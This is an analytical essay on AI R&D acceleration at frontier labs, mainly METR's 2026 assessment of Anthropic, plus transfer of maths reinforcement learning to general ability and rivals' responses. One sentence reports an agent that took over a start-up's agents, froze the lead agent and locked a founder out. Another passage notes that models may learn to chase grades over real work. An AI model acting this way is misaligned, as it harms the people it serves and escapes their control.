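METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and that it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR kept control of its conclusions but admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

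Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the day the assessment came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give others a roadmap. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

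His reason is itself weak evidence for the finding, because a company with nothing useful to hide would have less need to remove so much. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and news that its research had doubled in speed would appeal to prospective shareholders. METR had no such interest and saw the full evidence. Its staff still disagreed about how to interpret it, so outsiders should treat "about twice" as an informed opinion partly based on a measurement.

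### How firm the doubling is

METR's published estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the analyst handles the benchmarks. The figure falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other labs' models. If Anthropic sped up mainly by catching up with its rivals, its doubled pace is weak evidence of when the first general AI will arrive. METR offers catching up as one possible explanation. Another is that Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had.

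The philosopher Toby Ord also finds that the trend is only about 1.4 times as steep, using a different method. He excludes the one-off jump that large training runs tend to bring, because Mythos came from a much larger run than earlier Claude models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests something similar, based partly on leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of larger models. It adds that progress may return to a slower pace once compute is back on trend.

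Ord's objection is compatible with METR's finding on compute. A laboratory's training compute can grow steadily over several years while the compute used to train its models rises in steps, since no company trains a giant model every month. If one of those steps falls within a twelve-month window, it makes the trend line for that window steeper.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic did not allow it to publish, and that the benchmark trend was only the part it could publish. Rodriguez reports that the unpublished evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. She also says that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data and ended up convinced by it. Shlegeris may be right, but he is asking readers to give weight to evidence they haven't seen.

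There are two further reasons for caution about the scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast. Anthropic may also prepare its models more heavily for its own benchmarks than for Epoch AI's independent tests. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, has reportedly used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score so he could compare it with public ones, but a conversion can't remove any advantage from such preparation.

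Even a 1.4-fold speedup would be large. If AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI makes progress 1.3 times as fast, which is still above the threshold in most rows of the table.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had reason to measure the same thing, because its safety policy requires extra security and monitoring once AI has dramatically accelerated the company's research. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) describes the two ways of meeting this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The other is two years of normal progress in one year, provided that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration looks likely if the trend continues.

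In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that the acceleration was real but below a factor of two, and that the speed-up of 2025 had mostly come from things other than AI. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

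On 2 November, during its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it released Mythos 5.2 and said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The last two statements can both be true, because the 10 November statement was about where research is heading rather than a single model.

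It makes sense for a safety policy to count expected progress, because by the time benchmarks reveal an acceleration, the research behind it is already over. But the announcement is weaker evidence than it seems that AI has doubled the pace of research. Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it had METR leave out material that included its forecasts.

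### Faster work by individual researchers

The laboratories report much larger gains for individual work. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In a recurring test that asks a model to speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic reported these figures itself, without an audit, days after filing to go public.

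Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considers this very weak evidence because the answers came from informal Slack polls that people filled in with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own previous research had also shown that well-calibrated answers of this kind are hard to get.

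Anthropic's September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more direct measure, the share of research that AI performs itself. That share rose from close to zero in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people supervising.

OpenAI records how often its agents succeed at research tasks and how much its researchers use them.

| OpenAI's measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
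|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

Use by the median researcher roughly quadrupled in about two months, while the success rate on shorter tasks took seven months to double. Spending is an input, so it shows how much researchers value the agents but not how much research the agents produce. A figure from September has the same problem. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as more than three days of agent research output for every day a human researcher works, but Gear Live treats it as a measure of volume, which can include time spent on experiments that a good researcher would never have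 started.

Success also varies widely by task. OpenAI's agents worked without help in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs, 35% of attempts at launching them and 25% of attempts at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that high-level planning remained rare. The Rundown AI adds that the success charts in OpenAI's September report left out uncertain outcomes. It also notes that each active experimenter ran a record number of experiments in August, but that the available compute had grown too. OpenAI has published nothing comparable to METR's estimate, so outsiders cannot tell whether its models are improving twice as fast as before.

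### How much faster the researchers must work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why a twelvefold gain for individuals might only double overall progress. Cotra assumes that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by how much the laboratory's methods get out of each unit of it, so the growth rates of the two add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. To double the total, methods must improve three times as fast if they used to supply half the growth, or two and a half times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds.

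Researchers find better methods by having ideas and testing them, and the tests need chips. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments are equally important:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute grows no faster, doubling the rate of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the same rate takes more labour each month. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, which is close to what they report.

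The agreement depends on a survey that METR distrusts and a formula that Cotra chose for its simplicity. It also implies something that well-informed people found hard to believe a few months earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean that AI helps as much as if every employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, and considers such a gain very unlikely.

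The estimate is also sensitive to the amount of acceleration, so a modest revision to the benchmark trend would change it substantially. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same formula requires labour to increase by a factor of about 2.6 to 3.2, which is far less surprising than a factor of ten, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

The overall speedup, m, is much smaller than the gain in each researcher's productivity. By Cotra's formula, a tool that doubles every researcher's productivity makes methods improve about 1.4 times as fast. If methods supply half of all progress, overall progress speeds up by about a fifth. That is still enough to justify the detour if five years of work remain, but not if only 1.5 years remain.

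### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

The detour calculation holds m fixed, but Good's argument implies that m keeps rising as each AI helps build the next. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its research ability needs k times as much research as the one before. If the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, the next one takes k/2 times as long, so the doublings speed up if k is below 2 and slow down if it is above 2. But if the amount of compute for experiments stays fixed, the AI becomes only √2 times as fast after each doubling under Cotra's formula, and the doublings speed up only if k is below about 1.4.

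| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the fourth doubling, with no compute limit | Length of the fourth doubling, with fixed experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 months | 8 months |
| 1.5 times | 5 months | 14 months |
| 2.5 times | 23 months | 66 months |

The middle row shows how much the outcome depends on compute. Ideas become harder to find at the same rate in both columns, but one laboratory has an explosion and the other slows down slightly. Real laboratories keep buying chips, so they fall between the two.

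METR looked for limits of this kind and saw no evidence that algorithms, data or compute would impose a significant one in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell which limits METR came closest to taking seriously.

People also limit how fast the loop can run as long as they are part of it. If agents did 60% of the work ten times as fast, and people did the rest at their current speed, research overall would go about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the agents did their part instantly, it would go only 2.5 times as fast. The remaining 40% would have to shrink before research could get much faster, and it includes the planning that OpenAI's agents seldom do.

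Several forecasters nevertheless expect AI to automate AI research soon. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's measure of automation and projects that Claude will lead most internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and, because of METR's findings, considers superintelligence within one to two years much more likely than he did before.

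Greenblatt's change of mind deserves some weight because he had committed himself to a lower number. Todd's extrapolation deserves less, since the trend covers only a few months and AI presumably takes over the easier tasks first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying at the end of November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future". METR's interviews support the first of these claims. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that its independent contributions will soon matter more.

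### Whether higher scores mean more general AI

All these estimates mainly measure progress on tasks whose answers a computer or an examiner can easily check. General AI must also handle work that has no clear answer, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to such work.

This difference may not show up in an index. If three of ten tests cover programming, and their scores rise by 20 points while the others don't move, a simple average of the ten rises by six points. Epoch's index is more sophisticated than an average, but no method of combining scores can measure progress in an ability that none of the tests covers. Abilities such as remembering last month's mistakes or stopping to ask before a risky step may improve at a different rate. How much of Anthropic's doubling counts towards general AI depends largely on whether skill in programming and mathematics carries over to such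 abilities.

The scores may also understate progress. METR observes that AI's improvement on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A test can't measure further improvement once models answer nearly all its questions correctly, and the most important recent gains may be above that limit.

Narrow progress can matter even if it doesn't carry over by itself, because an AI that is excellent at research code can help people work on memory, judgement or anything else that general AI lacks. It shortens that work only where it consists of programming and experiments. If researchers don't know how to build a certain ability, faster experiments let them try more ideas, but the right idea still has to be among them. Sutskever thinks the field is roughly in this position with generalisation. If he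 is right, m for the missing part of general AI could be well below the 1.7 implied by METR's figures for well-specified tasks.

### The aim or the coding tools

Even if automating research greatly sped up progress, that would not show that pursuing superintelligence caused the speedup. The best-documented acceleration happened at Anthropic, which makes much of its money by selling AI to programmers. It began around when Claude became able to work on code for hours, which customers also wanted. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

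If a laboratory would have built a tool for its customers anyway, building it takes no resources from the research programme. The share s in the calculation is then zero, the threshold falls to 1, and any speed-up from the tool brings general AI nearer. But the laboratory would have had the same tool without pursuing superintelligence, so the speed-up should be credited to its product work rather than to that pursuit.

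Sales also pay for running the agents. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in the part of 2026 he covers. At list prices, a researcher who uses $2,400 of AI a day would use about $600,000 worth in a year of 250 working days. Laboratories don't pay list prices to use their own models, but they still have to pay for the chips.

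A straight-shot laboratory can rent the same coding tools as everybody else, but not the models that Anthropic and OpenAI keep for internal use. METR found the acceleration clearest when it included those models. Unless the laboratory builds equally good ones itself, it does its research with an older generation of assistants than its rivals have.

Some of the work looks like a deliberate attempt to automate research. OpenAI has set a target date for building an automated researcher, and Anthropic tests how well each new model can make training code run faster, a skill few of its customers need. If this goal changed which tasks the companies trained their models on, it accounts for part of the speed-up, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to show how much.

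The remaining step, from an assistant to a researcher that chooses its own questions, may be a better test of aiming for an automated researcher first. Ordinary customers have less use for an AI that plans a research programme than for one that fixes their software, and planning research is also where OpenAI's agents do least. If product work won't produce this ability, a laboratory has to divert effort from other work to build it, and the speedup needed to break even rises above 1 again. If the laboratory diverts half its effort for a year, the result would need to increase the new, faster pace by only another 12.5% if five years of work remain at that pace, but would need to double it again if only 18 months remain.

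## Whether superhuman skill in a few fields carries over to general ability

A laboratory that wants superhuman results soon has good reason to start with games, mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in these fields, so a model can practise on millions of problems without waiting for a person to grade them. Superhuman skill in mathematics brings general AI nearer only if some of that skill carries over to work that is harder to check, such as running a project or writing a clear report.

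Skill in one field may carry over to others. For example, a model that has practised equations might also get better at planning a journey without practising planning. Alternatively, only the training method may carry over, so the laboratory can use the same kind of training for planning but has to supply new tasks and run it again. Work on superhuman mathematics is also work on general AI if the skill carries over, but if only the method does, general AI has to wait until somebody applies that method to everything else.

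### Go, Dota 2 and a robot hand

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. It learnt first from human games and then by playing against itself. In 2017, AlphaZero started from random moves and used no human games. The same program learnt Go, chess and shogi, and beat the strongest existing software at each.

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and the one that played superhuman chess could not play Go at all. The method carried over much better than the skill. DeepMind later adapted the method to mathematics in AlphaProof, which treats a step in a formal proof somewhat like a move in a game. AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each new subject, people still had to define the possible moves and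 a way to tell success from failure.

OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2 in teams of five, beat the world champions in April 2019 after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games against itself. It used only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train a robot hand. PPO changes a network in small steps towards choices that earned more reward. The hand solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019 after practising in simulations with randomly varied physics. A conventional program chose the turns, and the network had to carry them out without dropping the cube. It succeeded in 60% of attempts from moderately difficult scrambles and 20% from the hardest.

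OpenAI used separate networks to play Dota 2 and to control a robot hand, so skill at the game did not improve control of the hand. OpenAI later closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said the reason was that the company could make faster progress in fields with more data.

PPO remained useful after both projects ended, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT to give answers that people preferred. The Dota team had thought such a long game would require fundamentally new methods, but with enough computing power, an existing algorithm worked much better than they expected. However, ChatGPT's command of language came from pre-training on text, which a much smaller group around Alec Radford was developing at OpenAI in the same years. The work on games therefore gave OpenAI some confidence in scaling and a way to refine a general system, but it did not produce the general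 system itself. General AI might be nearer today if the Dota team had worked on text from the start, though few people in 2017 had reason to think text more promising.

### How a model learns from checkable answers

Laboratories now use reinforcement learning on language models that have already read a great deal. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
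2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward r, for instance 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with those of the other attempts.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step gives each attempt a score

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

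If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. The laboratory therefore needs problems that the model solves occasionally, and harder ones as the model improves.

A model can surpass human ability at a problem if a program can recognise a solution, even if no person can find one. No such program exists for a difficult conversation with an employee. A laboratory can have people or another model grade the attempts, but the model being trained may then learn to get high grades instead of doing the work well.

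### What mathematics training did to a small model

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test of whether skill in mathematics carries over to other fields. The researchers first tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning-tuned models. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had failed to carry those gains to other fields. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment.

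Researchers trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics problems. One copy learnt by imitating a larger model's worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Another learnt by reinforcement learning (GRPO), with rewards only for correct final answers. The researchers then tested all the models on 12 sets of questions: four on mathematics, four on other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine), and four on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

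| Average score | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model's other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.

Both copies of the model improved greatly at mathematics, but the one trained by imitation lost more than half of its ability at non-reasoning tasks, while the other improved at those too. The training method mattered more than the subject. A laboratory that pursued superhuman mathematics by imitation could make its model less general.

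Huan and colleagues measure this effect with a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain in another group of tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. The reinforcement-learning model's index was about 80% for other reasoning tasks and 29% for non-reasoning tasks, which looks like a lot of transfer.

Most of the gain comes from two tests on which the base model did very badly. On ACPBench, a planning test, the base model scored 10.7 and the trained model 65.4. The imitator rose to 68.6, so the base model's low score may only reflect how it presented its answers. On CoQA, a test of conversation, the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without those two tests, the same formula gives an index of about 15% for other reasoning and 5% for the rest. The score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

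So reinforcement learning on mathematics did little harm to performance elsewhere and improved it somewhat, mostly in related subjects. This result is weaker than the published index suggests, but clearly better than that of the model trained by imitation.

The researchers think reinforcement learning does less damage because the model trains on its own attempts, which keeps it closer to how it already works. Their measurements partly support this. On mathematics, the internal representations of the reinforcement-learning model moved less than half as far as those of the model trained by imitation (8.5 against 19.2). On non-reasoning tasks they moved almost as far (36.9 against 38.2), even though the two models' scores differ most on those tasks. The models do differ on both kinds of task in how much their word choices changed, which was measured separately.

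In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues used reinforcement learning in six fields and found more mixed results. Models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained in other fields, but for logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they mostly improved only when trained on those tasks. The likely reason is that base models see far more mathematics, code and science in pre-training. If so, reinforcement learning in one field brings out abilities the model already has in another, and helps much less in fields where the model learned little during pre-training.

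Both experiments used models that are small by current standards. A leading laboratory trains its models on many kinds of task at once, so even its own staff may struggle to tell which training produced which ability.

### Superhuman mathematics from general models

In the largest laboratories, general models have produced superhuman mathematics. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points without internet access or software tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold medal that year below 20%. OpenAI said the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically on Olympiad tasks.

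OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the same reinforcement-learning system had helped train two other models. One was ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and the other came second in a programming final after writing code for nearly ten hours. This is good evidence that the method carries over to other work, at least where a program can judge success. OpenAI gave few details, so nobody outside the company could check how much the model's training had favoured mathematics.

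OpenAI made a similar claim when a model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said the proof, which outside mathematicians checked, came from "a new general-purpose reasoning model" rather than a system built for mathematics. The model may still have practised on a vast number of mathematics problems. But if OpenAI's description is right, the same line of models can provide both superhuman skill in mathematics and general ability, so a laboratory does not have to choose between them.

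### The results of autumn 2026

OpenAI started training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The best known concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced on 8 September that the equations can "blow up", meaning they give a fluid infinite speed at some points. Scientific American reported that the company had certified the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

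The larger release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* of 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt, whereas Navier–Stokes had taken a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, more than ten for each family of results, so the model presumably failed on most of them.

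OpenAI's AI-written math papers include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate answers to hard problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after somebody found a sign error, and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

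| Claim | Announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can blow up (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean proof, which does not match the written paper |
| 372 families of results (OpenAI) | 6 October | About 42% of main results in Lean |
| Kakeya conjecture true in every dimension (OpenAI) | 26 October | Published for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis false (OpenAI) | 26 October | Published for experts to study |
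| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | 1,147-page proof withheld |
| Riemann hypothesis true (Anthropic) | 20 November | Lean proof, confirmed by several independent checkers |

The three claims from 26 October are the least certain. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists is holding back the Yang–Mills proof until they are convinced it is correct.

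The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the firmest support. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician whose announcement Musk and LeCun argued about, published it as 17 million lines of Lean code. One day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library declared full confidence in the proof. Experts had vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis long before. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

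The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using one program to check another is less circular than it sounds. Lean's core is a small, strictly logical program that works nothing like a language model, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

This proof also settles part of the October release. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this because it says every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2, so OpenAI's claim is true even if the manuscript's proof contains a mistake.

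### Mathematics that a computer cannot check

The same results show that the models' skill is uneven even within mathematics. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The model produced a correct proof that a computer could check, but its paper misled readers about that proof, and no computer check caught the mismatch.

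Alpöge published no readable proof. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admits that his account of the parts Claude worked out, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

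Within five days, Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. They also published a longer version meant to be easier to read. Shortening a proof is another task that a computer can check, by counting the lines and confirming that the proof still works. Explaining the proof is taking longer. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page account with the help of three companies' models, but it still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

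It is still unclear how original the mathematics is. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's earlier results combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. The magazine attributes the model's success to superhuman patience in fitting known ideas together rather than to a deep intellectual leap. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

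That kind of patience would be useful in any field with a large literature. It is harder to say whether it would help when no paper contains the needed idea. Stepanov's method had been available for more than half a century and nobody had made it work for whole numbers, so the Riemann proof is hard to dismiss as routine assembly of existing ideas.

### The same models at other work

Writing is probably the best comparison, because language models have seen more of it than of anything else. In late November thezvi still judged AI "remarkably bad at it", but Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, called Google's new Gemini Neon great at writing. No checker can settle this disagreement, and the lack of one also makes it hard to train models to write well.

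In a more careful test, the journalist Kelsey Piper chose a detective novel so obscure that the models couldn't reproduce any of its text, gave them the lead-up to a scene and asked them to predict what came next. In her experience, they write better when asked to predict than when asked to write. If she is right, pre-training gave the models a skill that later training partly hides, much as the imitating model in Huan and colleagues' experiment lost abilities it once had.

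Long computer tasks fall between mathematics and writing because a program can check some of the results. In October, when OpenAI released its 372 families of results, its agents still failed at most research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. The agents may not have used the model that wrote the proofs. OpenAI has not released that model, so nobody outside the company can test whether the best AI model at mathematics is any good at other things. The European Mathematical Society (2026) objects to the lack of release on grounds of open science.

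AI agents are quickly getting better at everyday errands. In early October, thezvi wrote that AI for consumers was not yet good enough to spread widely. By late November, thezvi thought shopping agents were becoming useful to ordinary people, and reported that purchases through agents had grown 80-fold in three months, from a tiny base. Agents still fail in strange ways. In one case thezvi quotes, an agent running on Astra 6.2 took over a start-up's group of agents, froze the lead agent and locked one of the founders out.

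Physical work has the least in common with proving theorems. A robot has to try each action in real time, or in a simulation that may be wrong, and a mistake can break something. LeCun's complaint about driving still applies in the month of the Riemann proof.

### Whether the gap is closing

Between July 2025 and November 2026, models went from school competition problems to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They made no comparable progress in writing, and agents still fail at most of a day's research work despite rapid gains in computer tasks. The gap between mathematics and work that is harder to check has therefore probably widened, although the weaker abilities also improved.

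General AI arrives when the weakest necessary ability reaches the level of a capable person, however far ahead mathematics is by then. A widening gap between strong and weak abilities therefore doesn't by itself mean a delay. The effect on timing depends on whether work on checkable tasks improves the weak abilities faster than direct work on them would.

Say that a year of work on checkable tasks produces c units of skill at those tasks, and that a share τ of this carries over to an ability that general AI still lacks. A year of direct work on that ability produces d units of it. The detour through checkable tasks is quicker if

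τ × c > d, or in other words c/d > 1/τ

Huan and colleagues' index can serve as a very rough stand-in for τ:

| Kind of ability | Share carried over | How much more productive checkable training must be |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning, all tests | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Other reasoning, without ACPBench | 15% | 7 times |
| Non-reasoning tasks, all tests | 29% | 3.4 times |
| Non-reasoning tasks, without CoQA | 5% | 20 times |

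A factor of seven or even 20 is conceivable, because a computer can grade proofs at almost no cost, while a good human examiner is slow and expensive. But that is a large factor to rely on, and the direct route gets cheaper whenever a laboratory finds a better way to grade ordinary work.

The history and the newer evidence mostly suggest that the method carries over, and that the skill does to a lesser extent. If so, any delay depends on how laboratories use the method. If they apply it to computer work, errands and writing as soon as they find ways to check the output, pursuing superhuman mathematics delays general AI very little. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that an internal version of Astra produced. The tokens for all ten would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for its Sol model.

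Pursuing superintelligence directly would delay general AI more if success in proving famous theorems led a laboratory to keep its best researchers and most of its training problems in mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic have a reason to broaden their models' abilities because their paying customers want help with ordinary work. A laboratory that pursued superintelligence directly, without such customers, would have to broaden its models' abilities without that pressure.

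## How rivals, governments and the public respond

A laboratory that announces it is pursuing superintelligence can change when general AI arrives even if its own research fails. Rivals who believe the announcement may spend more and release models sooner, which would bring general AI nearer. Governments, employees and the public may also believe the announcement and demand limits, which would delay general AI.

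### Whether rivals speed up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that his company, Anthropic, can pull others towards safer practices with more force when it leads, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race there too. Neither names a rival that raised its budget or changed its goal because of Anthropic, so they only assert this link.

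In the clearest dated case, a rival reacted to a product that millions of people were using rather than to a statement of purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, recalls that the start of the race caught Google unprepared even though it had developed the underlying technology.

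Microsoft is the best candidate for a company that began pursuing superintelligence in response to a rival. It announced its superintelligence team in November 2025, five months after Meta set up its own. Microsoft may have been racing Meta, but a contract had also just stopped limiting its research, which would explain the timing equally well.

By August 2026, the heads of two rivals, Microsoft and Amazon, had said publicly that they were comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier. Siegler points out that this is easier to say for companies with large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Microsoft and Amazon still have teams trying to build frontier models.

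Rivals' quickest documented responses are to restraint. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do the same. When Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, OpenAI replied with its own proposals within hours. But such promises cost much less than data centres, so they are weak evidence about budgets.

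Governments also talk about a race. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reports Amodei's view that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies. Aguirre thinks countries fall into an arms race because they fear a rival's decisive advantage. These statements describe motives, but none identifies spending that one government increased because another had announced a superintelligence programme.

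Racing could still matter a great deal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that general AI needs a hundred times today's compute. A laboratory that triples its compute every year would reach that level in 4.2 years, and one that quadruples it would take 3.3. Those are roughly the recent growth rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending. If rivalry alone accounted for the difference, it would bring general AI forward by about ten months, but nobody knows how much of the growth comes from rivalry rather than customer demand.

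### Demands for a ban and a letter from staff

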